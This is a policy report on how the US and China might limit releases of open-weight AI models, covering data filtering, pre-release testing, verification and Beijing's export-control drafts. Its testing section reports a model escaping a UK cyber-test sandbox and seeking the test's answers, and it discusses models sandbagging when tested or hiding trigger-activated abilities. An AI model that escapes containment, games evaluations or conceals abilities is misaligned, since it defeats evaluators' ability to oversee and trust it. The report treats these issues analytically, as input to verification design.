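The evidence on filtering training data is less clear for specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that malicious users may still be able to recover abilities that the developer tried to filter out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still called it an open question whether the good results from language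 models carry over to biology models.

K3.1 Pro may not share those good results either. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had never seen the filtered material, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which already had some hacking ability, and filtered only the training data it added. The biology experiments also mostly measured whether a model knew certain facts. A model that can program well may relearn hacking more easily than a model that knows little virology can relearn virology. Nobody appears to have published a test of how quickly further training undoes Moonshot's filtering.

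A broken promise to filter training data would be very hard to notice, because published weights don't come with a list of that data. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, solved 85.7 percent of the same hacking tasks. That is almost exactly halfway between the scores of the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro, so nobody could tell from the score whether DeepSeek had filtered anything. Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison, since they have only the filtered version. To enforce a filtering requirement, inspectors would need to see the training data, which companies guard closely. It is more practical to judge developers by whether a model falls under a threshold, and to let them use filtering as one way of getting it there.

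### Testing before release

A testing rule requires the developer to submit a finished model to an evaluator and to publish the weights only if the model passes. If it fails, the developer can change it and try again. The evaluator can look at more than raw ability, such as how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards, or whether the developer has tested the model with the kinds of tools an attacker would add. This could catch dangers that a single score misses, but it also gives the evaluator more discretion and gives companies more to dispute.

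The most sensitive question is who would evaluate the models. Moonshot would not give an unpublished model to the US government, and Amazon would not give one to China's. So each government would have to test its own country's models against the common standard, and the other could repeat the tests once the weights were public. Chinese proposals for tiered release, with stricter conditions for riskier models, would also need this kind of evaluator.

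Z.ai has shown what a company might do under such a rule. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than the company had planned. It published them on 28 August after two more weeks of safety assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

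This is a useful but modest precedent. Z.ai set its own standard, judged for itself whether the model met it, and then published a model that was among the best at finding flaws. Some of the protections it described, such as screening risky requests and monitoring what the model does, work on Z.ai's servers and do not come with the downloaded weights. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That covers big cloud companies but does not stop a ransomware gang from using the model.

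Foreign governments have already tested Chinese models without Beijing's help. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated company network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. CAISI has also published a detailed assessment of GLM-5.2, with its methods in appendices, so Chinese specialists can see how it reached its conclusions. A shared standard could begin with tests like these. If Chinese testers ran them on the same published weights and got similar results, both sides would have some reason to trust later results.

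A company might breach the limit by publishing a model without a test report, which would be obvious. It might also submit a harmless version for testing and publish a more dangerous one. The evaluator can guard against this by recording a hash of the tested file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one number is altered. Anyone who downloads the published weights can calculate the code again and compare. Finally, a dishonest or careless evaluator might pass a model it should have failed. The other government could discover this by repeating the tests, but only after publication.

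### Shared tests with no duty to withhold

The weakest option is a list of tests that developers in both countries run before they publish a model. Each developer reports the results and then decides for itself whether to release the weights.

This would not by itself stop a company from releasing weights, but it would provide a useful warning, particularly if the company reports when it launches hosted access. Hospitals, banks and software companies would learn that an open model with a certain skill was about to appear. In K3.1 Pro's case, they would have had 12 days' notice. Bad results would also embarrass a company that released the weights anyway, which could matter if it had foreign business customers.

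It is by far the easiest rule for Beijing to accept, because Chinese companies already publish much of this information. Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3 has a section on hacking ability that emerged faster than expected, and Moonshot reported its results with and without filtering. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. But each company picks its own tests, so nobody can compare Moonshot's 81 percent with anything Z.ai or Amazon has measured. A common list of tests would fix this. It would also fit the exchange on testing methods that Bessent described in November and the shared grading of risks that the Chinese preview of the talks put first.

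A missing report would be easy to spot. A false one would be harder to detect, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power could repeat the tests and expose a large discrepancy.

### What outsiders can check

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement on AI safety would be "impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to keep to it. He expects Beijing to treat limits on its AI as arms control, which it has long resisted. Loke and Casper take nearly the opposite view of open-weight models in The Wire China. Because anyone can inspect published weights, they write, the two countries need neither blind trust nor special inspection arrangements.

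They are partly talking about different things. McGuire is discussing AI agreements in general, including limits on what China may develop. To verify those, the United States would need to know what happens inside Chinese laboratories and data centres. A release limit, however, forbids a public act. A company that publishes weights to win users has to tell people where to find them, so the other government finds out too.

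Loke and Casper are right, then, about the most likely breach of a ban or a delay, in which a company openly publishes a model it should have held back. McGuire's objection holds for a duty to filter, because the evidence stays inside the company. Testing falls in between, because outsiders can check the published model but not what the evaluator saw or missed.

Timing limits Loke and Casper's argument, because outsiders can inspect the weights only once they are public, and by then thousands of people may have copies. An inspector might find a forbidden nuclear missile before anyone fires it, but a forbidden model release would be discovered only after the damage was done, when the injured side could only complain, retaliate or publish models of its own. Detection helps mainly because a company or government that expects to be caught may decide not to break the rule.

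### Where detection fails

Leaks are the most awkward case. An employee might copy the weights of a model that its developer was withholding, or hackers might steal them, and the file would appear online just as if the company had released it. Washington would suspect Beijing of allowing a Chinese leak, and Beijing could suspect the same of an American one. An agreement could reduce this suspicion by requiring each side to report thefts quickly through the new incident channel and companies to guard withheld weights properly. Neither measure would recover leaked weights, and a company could still leak a model deliberately and report it as stolen.

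If someone posts a model under an invented name, specialists can compare its weights and answers with those of known models. They will often find a strong resemblance, since a developer that starts from an existing model usually leaves most of its structure intact. But the resemblance does not show who made the new model. K3's weights are public, so a model that looks like K3 could come from Moonshot or from anyone else who trained K3 further.

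Releasing a model through a third country would be a more respectable way round the rule. A Chinese or American company could give its weights to a subsidiary or partner in, say, Singapore, which would publish them under its own name. The agreement should therefore cover any model trained by a company in either country, wherever it is uploaded. It still could not bind a developer in a third country that had trained its own model on published Chinese weights. For now, that developer would need a lot of computing power to improve much on the original, but this will become less of an obstacle.

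Disputes over scores are almost certain, because a model's result depends on how long it may work, how many attempts it gets and what tools the testers give it. On one test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge researcher, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it open files, run code and act on its own. Two honest testers using different software could disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking also differ. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a narrower range for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's scale. An agreement would have to fix the time, the number of attempts and the tools in advance, and specify who settles disagreements.

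Test scores are sometimes wrong. During a British hacking test, Kimi K3 got out of its closed test environment through a configuration mistake and reached the internet, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Constantin reports that the model looked for the test's answers. A model that finds the answers will seem more capable than it is, and its developer would have good grounds to contest a ban based on the result.

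A test that understates a model's abilities is more dangerous than one that overstates them. A model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, or a developer may train it to hide an ability until a user types a particular phrase. Open weights make this somewhat easier to investigate, because testers can examine the model's internal workings and train it further to see whether the ability suddenly returns. This takes time and skill, though, and can still miss a hidden ability, so neither government should treat a single pass as final. If later testing of a published model revealed a hidden ability, the agreement could at least require the developer to explain it before releasing another model.

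Finally, outsiders can examine a model that its developer publishes or sells access to, but they know almost nothing about one that stays inside a company or a ministry. A release limit would leave both governments free to build such models and use them against each other. McGuire would see this as a serious flaw, and it would be one in an agreement meant to restrain the two militaries. It matters less for an agreement about non-state actors, because criminals can't use a model they can't access. The practical risk is that someone privately passes the weights to a friendly hacking group. Such a transfer would probably go undetected, so each side would have to rely on whatever trust it had in the other.

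### The terms to propose

A shared list of tests is the right opening request. The two sides could try it first on models that are already public, such as K3.1 Pro and Ergo, so that neither would have to reveal a secret or give up a release. If their testers can't get similar scores for the same model weights, negotiating a threshold would be pointless.

If they can, the best limit to ask for is a delay that applies only to models above an agreed level of hacking ability. It would not affect most releases, and it would cost a company less than a permanent ban. A dispute over a model's score would affect only some months of waiting, and the release date would make a breach easy to prove. For biology, the request should be an indefinite ban with regular reviews, since six months may not be enough to prepare a defence against a new virus. Both rules would also have to bind American companies.

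Filtering should remain voluntary under such an agreement. If a company could release a model as soon as it brought the model's score below the limit, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to filter more thoroughly than it did in October.

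## What China would give up

For now, Chinese companies decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, and they publish them mostly for commercial reasons. The state also benefits, but in different ways, so a limit could badly hurt a start-up like Moonshot while doing little harm to Beijing.

### What the companies gain

Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, told Mallaby in July that Chinese companies began giving models away because the models were not very good and few people would have tried them otherwise (*The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*). DeepSeek's success in January 2025 then showed how much attention an open model could bring. Start-ups use that attention to find investors and staff, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Researchers at these companies also want the respect of their peers abroad,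 which a published model can earn them.

Open release also helps Chinese developers with their shortage of chips. Training a model takes far less computing power than serving it to millions of customers, and Schneider estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, an American cloud company can run the model for American customers without using Moonshot's chips.

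But the customer then pays the cloud company, and the developer gets nothing unless its licence says otherwise. Schneider called the revenues of Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, "a joke" compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese investors keep funding such companies in the hope of later profits. According to Schneider, DeepSeek has told its investors that it is running a science laboratory and doesn't want to hear about business models.

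Alibaba can make money from open models more easily because it is China's leading cloud provider. A business that starts with a free Qwen model may go on to rent Alibaba's servers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Alibaba with DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have no large cloud of their own and use other companies' infrastructure.

Competition makes it hard for one company to stop publishing its models' weights while others continue. The head of the search company Baidu had long praised closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from rivals' free models. A release limit that bound every company would remove some of that pressure, so a company might accept a common rule even if it would never withhold its best model on its own.

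### How widely people use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most careful count of downloads, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. People had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year. In February 2026, 70 percent of new adapted versions started from a Chinese model.

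Downloads are a rough measure of use. Every request for a model's files counts, so automated software tests inflate the totals. But a bank that downloaded a model once and ran it for thousands of employees would add only a single download.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, measure use more directly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from December 2025 to November 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models are Chinese, and those seven account for 83 percent of all open-weight tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that in the week to 22 November, the Chinese models among the top nine handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens.

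Token counts make cheap models look stronger than they are, because customers use them for bulk work, but spending has also shifted towards Chinese models. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together received 34 percent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models for programming in the week of 9 November, up from about 4 percent in early December 2025. The figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026). They show strong demand among developers who compare models and switch easily. They exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't measure China's share of AI use worldwide.

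The download and OpenRouter figures also cover rather different models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about 82 percent. Across all countries, roughly three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are small enough to run on a good laptop. The two most-used models on OpenRouter in November were from DeepSeek, which is known for large models. A limit on only the most capable models would not affect most downloads, but it could affect much of the business on OpenRouter.

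### What the state gains

Open models help Chinese industry and government adopt AI quickly, since an organisation can adapt a free model and keep its data on its own machines. Meinhardt and colleagues report one count from March 2025 that found at least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems. Beijing wants AI adopted quickly across the economy, under a programme called AI Plus.

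China could keep much of this gain under a release limit. If the agreement allowed it, a developer could install an unpublished model for a ministry or a steelmaker under contract and require the customer to guard the weights. Small firms and universities would find such contracts harder to get.

Open models also help China's diplomacy. Beijing contrasts them with American chip controls and closed models, and offers them as a way for poorer countries to share in AI. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July, has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Huawei markets cloud services with DeepSeek's models in Africa. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a once-in-a-generation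 chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

Schneider doubts that free models create much dependence. A port or railway that China builds abroad can tie a country's trade to China for decades, but a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can replace it whenever it likes. He also thinks a government that no longer trusts American suppliers may prefer building its own models to relying on China's. He is probably right about downloaded weights, but dependence is more likely where a Chinese company also runs the servers, as Huawei does, and Huawei could host a model with unpublished weights.

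An agreement with the United States could still embarrass China. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was criticising American policy, but developing countries could make the same complaint about China if it agreed to withhold its best models. China could defend a delay more easily than a ban, since everyone would eventually get the models.

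The last benefit to the state is that open weights push down the prices US companies can charge for AI. Those companies pay for new chips and larger training runs partly by selling access to closed models. Chip controls are meant to preserve their lead, but if customers can do nearly the same work with a cheap Chinese model on an American cloud, US companies have to charge less and may have less to invest. Mallaby calls open weights China's "counterweapon" to chip controls, and Webster suggests that Chinese leaders may value them for a similar reason. This account of Chinese motives is an American inference. Schneider thinks the strategy emerged by accident and that officials adopted it later.

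The evidence that open-weight models are pushing down OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices is fairly good, but it is much less clear that this has slowed the companies' research. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 at the end of November. OpenRouter attributes 28 percent of the fall to customers who moved to cheaper open-weight models, and 33 percent to the reuse of stored input. The average reflects changes in what customers bought, so the 84 percent drop doesn't mean that every model's list price fell that much. OpenAI and Anthropic have also introduced cheaper, less capable products, according to 凤凰网科技, but both companies are still growing.

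### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping has publicly endorsed both openness and control. In his speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" so that every industry could benefit from AI. He also called on them to "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" through laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems that would prevent malicious use (*Full text*, official English version; Xi, 2026).

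Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an objection he could easily raise against an American request for release limits. But he called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically.

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues that the speech left the balance between development and security undecided, though some observers took its line on open source as proof that China would keep publishing whatever the danger. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed, and it covers more than open weights. Xi has also paired development with security since at least 2014, and Chinese regulations on generative AI do the same. Webster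 thinks the government wants both and has not yet worked out how much of one it would give up for the other.

Schaefer reads the speech as somewhat more favourable to openness. She thinks China is not ready to abandon open source but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Arcesati notes media reports that limits on foreign access to Chinese models might be coming. All three readings are consistent with a narrow limit, but none gives reason to think Xi would accept a general ban.

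Xi's concrete offers to developing countries wouldn't conflict with a narrow limit either, because China can deliver them without publishing its most dangerous models. He promised 5,000 places on training and seminar programmes, centres for applying AI with regional organisations such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

### Alibaba's changes of policy

Alibaba's record suggests that at least one large company doesn't need to release its best models openly. Earlier this year it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has the servers to reach customers itself and wants to sell them other cloud services.

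In August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. It had not done this before for a model in the Max line, its largest, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba also followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue that outside hosts earned from the model. This is a compromise between open and closed, because anyone can get the weights but a company that sells access to the model is supposed to pay.

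Three months later Alibaba changed course again. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept the weights closed, but promised to publish smaller models in the series (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). On 8 December a Thai news report, PostToday's *เปิดตัว Qwen4-Max …* (2026), still described the model as no longer open, and Alibaba does not appear to have announced a date for releasing the weights.

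Alibaba made the last change even though Moonshot had just published a strong competitor. On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 and Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, though Alibaba reported better results on some other coding tests. Alibaba evidently thinks it can sell a closed model to customers who could download a good open one. Few other Chinese companies could take the same risk, because few have a cloud business like Alibaba's.

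### How much a narrow limit would cost

China would give up a great deal under a ban on all open-weight releases. The ban would end the supply of new small models that make up most downloads, and developers abroad would gradually build on American or European models instead. It would also remove the most visible part of what Beijing offers developing countries.

China would give up far less if the limit covered only the few models with dangerous hacking abilities. Alibaba could keep publishing small Qwen models, and Chinese businesses could keep adapting them. China would mainly lose some prestige and some ability to push down American prices, since both depend more on its strongest models. If the limit were an indefinite ban with a fixed threshold, those losses would grow as more models crossed the threshold.

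With a delay of 180 days, for example, the losses would be even smaller. Customers who needed the latest abilities would have to use a hosted model for longer, and American companies could charge them more, but older open models would still be available for routine work. Schneider wonders how many businesses need the newest model. If few do, most of the pressure on American companies' prices would continue.

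Companies would also keep some of the attention their models attract if they had to delay releasing the weights. Kimi K3 caused an uproar in Washington in July, before Moonshot had published its weights. The promise of publication probably added to it, but Moonshot could still make that promise with a later date.

The chip shortage is the more serious problem, because during the delay other companies couldn't download the model and serve the customers whom the developer lacked the chips to serve. Moonshot could avoid this by licensing the unpublished weights to a few cloud companies. It already seeks a share of hosts' revenue, and it could bargain harder with hosts that had no free copy.

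Suppose, for illustration, that customers would spend $100 million on a new Moonshot model during the delay, that Moonshot's own chips could serve a quarter of that demand, and that licensed hosts would serve the rest and pay Moonshot a fifth of their sales. Moonshot would take in $25 million from its own service and $15 million from the hosts. Without the hosts, it would take in only the $25 million and lose the other customers. An agreement that allowed licensed hosting would therefore be much easier for Chinese start-ups to accept. But each host would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and Washington would have to let American cloud companies sign the contracts.

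### Which companies would gain or lose

Alibaba would probably gain from a limit on releasing the strongest open-weight models. It already keeps its best model closed, it has its own servers, and the limit would not affect its popular small models. It would also face less competition from free models like Moonshot's Kimi. But Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot and Z.ai, so losses at those companies would offset some of its gain.

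Other large companies with their own infrastructure, such as Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, would be in a similar position. Baidu might welcome a reason to return to the closed strategy its chief executive used to defend. Huawei would lose free access to the newest models for its cloud, but it could afford to license them.

Moonshot would probably lose the most. It depends on one flagship model at a time, that model is likely to be above any useful threshold, and the company has few chips of its own. Z.ai has much the same problem, and a six-month wait would hurt it far more than its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 did.

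DeepSeek's losses are harder to judge. Its latest model did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, so its next one could easily fall under a limit. If it really cares little about revenue, it would lose less money than its rivals, but openness is a large part of its reputation and may help it recruit. It could probably keep its government customers, because it already installs models on their machines.

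Beijing may not give these losses much weight. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the crackdown on technology platforms that began in late 2020 as evidence that the government will restrain successful private companies when it wants more control. But DeepSeek and Moonshot are now symbols of China's progress under American restrictions, and a rule that hurt them but not Alibaba would be awkward to explain at home, especially if it came from Washington. Licensed hosting, or state help with computing power, would reduce the companies' losses.

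### If China took the lead

If Chinese companies publish their models mainly because they are behind, they may stop once they catch up, since a company with the best model in the world wouldn't need to give it away to get attention. Schneider's account of how the practice began supports this. Schaefer adds that as models grow and training costs more, companies will be tempted to charge for access to recover the money.

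Events so far fit this view only in part. Alibaba released the weights of its largest model in August and kept the next one closed in November, although China did not overtake the United States in between. Moonshot released the weights of the stronger K3.1 Pro that same autumn. Having enough servers seems to matter at least as much as being ahead, and Schneider expects China's disadvantage in chips to last another five years. Even a leading Chinese start-up might therefore publish its weights because it could not serve the whole world, or it could keep the model closed and charge high prices to the customers it had room for.

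Beijing might also become more cautious if China took the lead. Chinese experts have told Webster that they expect American companies to run into the worst dangers first, which gives Chinese officials time to react. Without that warning, China would have more reason to hold a new model back.

If Chinese companies are likely to close their best models anyway, Beijing would give up less by agreeing to a limit than it seems to today, and Washington should be careful not to concede too much in return. But waiting for that to happen would be risky, because the models that worry Washington now come from companies that are still behind and have good reasons to publish.

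## How Beijing could restrict releases, and what it has done so far

The Chinese government currently lets companies decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it could take over that decision quickly. Webster thinks the government could certainly block a release, by law or otherwise. He concludes that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Officials were still discussing what the rules should be when Kimi K3 came out, which may be a simpler explanation for why they did not block these releases.

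### Who could stop a release

The commerce ministry has the clearest legal power to restrict releases. Under the Foreign Trade Law, it and other ministries keep a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001 and can add AI technologies without a new law.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, controls which AI services companies may offer to the public in China. Under interim rules that it issued with six other ministries in 2023, developers have to register these services, and an article in Lawfare calls registration a condition of survival for them. But the rules exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, so they do not clearly cover a company that only publishes a model's weights for others to run. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected the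 regulator's lead in AI policy to become less secure as rules moved beyond online content, its speciality. The regulator still has leverage over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because all three run chatbots in China.

Chinese officials could restrict open weights if they feared that dissidents would use the models to get around censorship. Webster doubts that this would lead to a clampdown. The most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to reach large numbers of Chinese people would still have to go through platforms that check identities.

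The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, can block foreign investments on security grounds. It used this power on Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became famous in spring 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. According to the magazine 南风窗, several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. The commission prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. A company that hoped to escape a release limit by moving to Singapore would have to take this case into account, although it did not involve published weights.

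Officials could probably get a company to hold a model back by asking privately, without using any formal power. The companies have most of their staff and offices in China, and they depend on the state for permits and sometimes for business. Outsiders could not tell whether a company was responding to such a request or making a commercial decision. For example, Alibaba had good commercial reasons to keep Qwen4-Max closed in November, but outsiders cannot rule out a request from Beijing.

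Existing standards do not forbid releases either. The national AI safety governance framework, whose version 2.0 came out in September 2025, lists risks and recommends responses, but it is not binding law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Concern about open models therefore appeared in official documents well before Mythos.

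### The roundtable and the summer meetings

In May 2026, Chinese legal experts at a roundtable on rules for open-source AI proposed three tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would either not be released publicly or be limited to use within China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Publication there gives the proposal some standing but does not make it government policy.

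If nobody could publish a top-tier model, its weights would stay on a few well-guarded servers. If companies could instead distribute it within China, thousands of firms and universities might hold copies, and one careless or dishonest employee could put the weights online for everyone. Limiting the model to domestic use would keep it from criminals abroad only if the developer chose its customers carefully and made them guard the weights.

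Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had spent about a month discussing restrictions with leading companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Its report relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the state planning agency attended. They discussed overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Two of the sources said the possible limits covered open models as well as closed ones.

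One source said officials had also considered using the national security law to punish anyone who leaked or stole a company's AI technology, and had raised the possibility of restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Two sources said that the government had not decided the scope of the limits and that they might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect. The two government bodies and the three companies did not answer its questions.

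FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presented the meetings as a sign of Beijing's growing concern about the hacking abilities of its own models. The Reuters report only partly supports this. Its sources said officials feared Mythos, an American model, because they thought Washington would use it against China. The ideas about theft and investors are more about protecting Chinese technology than keeping hacking tools away from criminals.

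In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concluded that Beijing was moving toward the roundtable's three tiers. Two months later, the government published a draft that was much more favorable to open releases.

### The October draft

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026). They also introduced a temporary rule that took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It requires companies to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, including by licensing it for use abroad. Registration is not approval, and companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

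The proposed restrictions would apply to any large model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has more than two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. According to 南风窗, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that models of any size face restrictions if they were trained on what the state classes as "important data", and that the draft forbids the export of those trained on "core data".

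财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) explains that the draft exempts models whose weights are already public and gives future open releases automatic licences. A commerce ministry spokesperson told reporters that companies would in effect be able to export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. The spokesperson also addressed the other ways of supplying a restricted model to foreign users.

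| How foreign users get a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the rules |
| Newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Weights installed on other servers abroad | Licence required |

Under the draft, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give unpublished weights to one carefully chosen American cloud company, but would automatically get a licence to release them to everybody, including criminals. A government that was mainly worried about the spread of dangerous models would restrict open release more tightly than private transfers. The draft would also hinder the licensed hosting that could make a release delay affordable for Chinese start-ups, so if the two countries agreed on a delay, Beijing would have to make those private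 licences easier to get.

However, the draft treats publishing weights as a form of export, and granting an automatic licence for it implies that the commerce ministry has the power to license it. The ministry could therefore carry out a release limit by removing the automatic licence for models above some threshold, without a new law from the legislature. It would have to adapt the procedure, because applicants must name the recipient and the destination country on the current form, and published weights have no particular recipient.

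Two entries in the draft concern hacking: it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities with it, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) also notes. It is unclear how these entries would apply to a general model that can do both. One of the lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, that companies may not export prohibited technology at all. If that ban applies to published weights and the ministry counts a strong general model as a malicious-code generator, the ministry could already refuse a release. If the entry covers only specialised tools, it would hardly affect Kimi or GLM. The final text, or guidance on how to apply it, should settle this. The lawyers said that companies were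 now most interested in such guidance.

### Releases that went ahead

Chinese companies kept publishing strong models after the July report. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights that month, Alibaba followed in August with Qwen3.8-Max, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after its safety delay. The October draft did not stop the releases either. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the state, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the temporary rule and completed open releases and overseas licensing. The claim rests on that account, because neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to Stan. If the claim is accurate, registration took six days at most.

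The best evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched a week after the draft appeared. It is built on K3, which is above the size threshold. Officials had 12 days to object before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Either they saw no need to, or they did not yet know how capable the model was. Moonshot had published its own hacking scores, but AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 came a month later.

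These releases show that Beijing was still willing in early November to let its companies publish very capable models. They are weaker evidence that it will allow the next generation, because the temporary rule requires only registration and the ministries do not appear to have issued the final catalogue. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and changed some entries over several months as the industry developed. Officials may change the entries again.

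The same post argues that openness helps safety. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so once the weights are public, many research institutes and governments can look for dangers and reproduce each other's findings. That is true, and it would help the two governments compare tests, but testers who find a serious danger in a published model cannot do much about it.

### What the companies have promised

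In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe dangers by having people attack them (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal safety teams. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the work, and a state think tank under the ministry announced the commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments that 16 companies from around the world made in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul.

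The Chinese signatories promised to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, a promise missing from the Seoul text. The Seoul companies promised to define levels of risk that they would not cross and to say what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese commitments include no such levels, so a signatory can test a model, report that it is dangerous, publish the weights anyway and still claim to have kept most of its commitments.

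Chinese companies have done better on transparency than on safeguards. Moonshot published its hacking results with and without data filtering, and Z.ai explained why it was holding back GLM-5.3, a delay that resembles what the Seoul commitments call for. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Kimi K3 both ended up helping with hacking tasks in the government tests, which is hard to reconcile with "appropriate" measures for an open model. These examples cover only a few companies, and there appears to be no public audit of all 17 signatories.

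The commitments may matter more as a preview of regulation. Singer notes that the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the alliance added a red line for open weights to its commitments, that would be good evidence that the government was considering one.

### A national asset or a dangerous tool

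Beijing could restrict open weights for two reasons. It might see a leading model as a national asset and want to keep it from rivals, above all the United States, or it might see the model as dangerous and want to keep it from anyone who could misuse it. Either reason could lead to a ban on publishing the strongest models, and officials can hold both at once.

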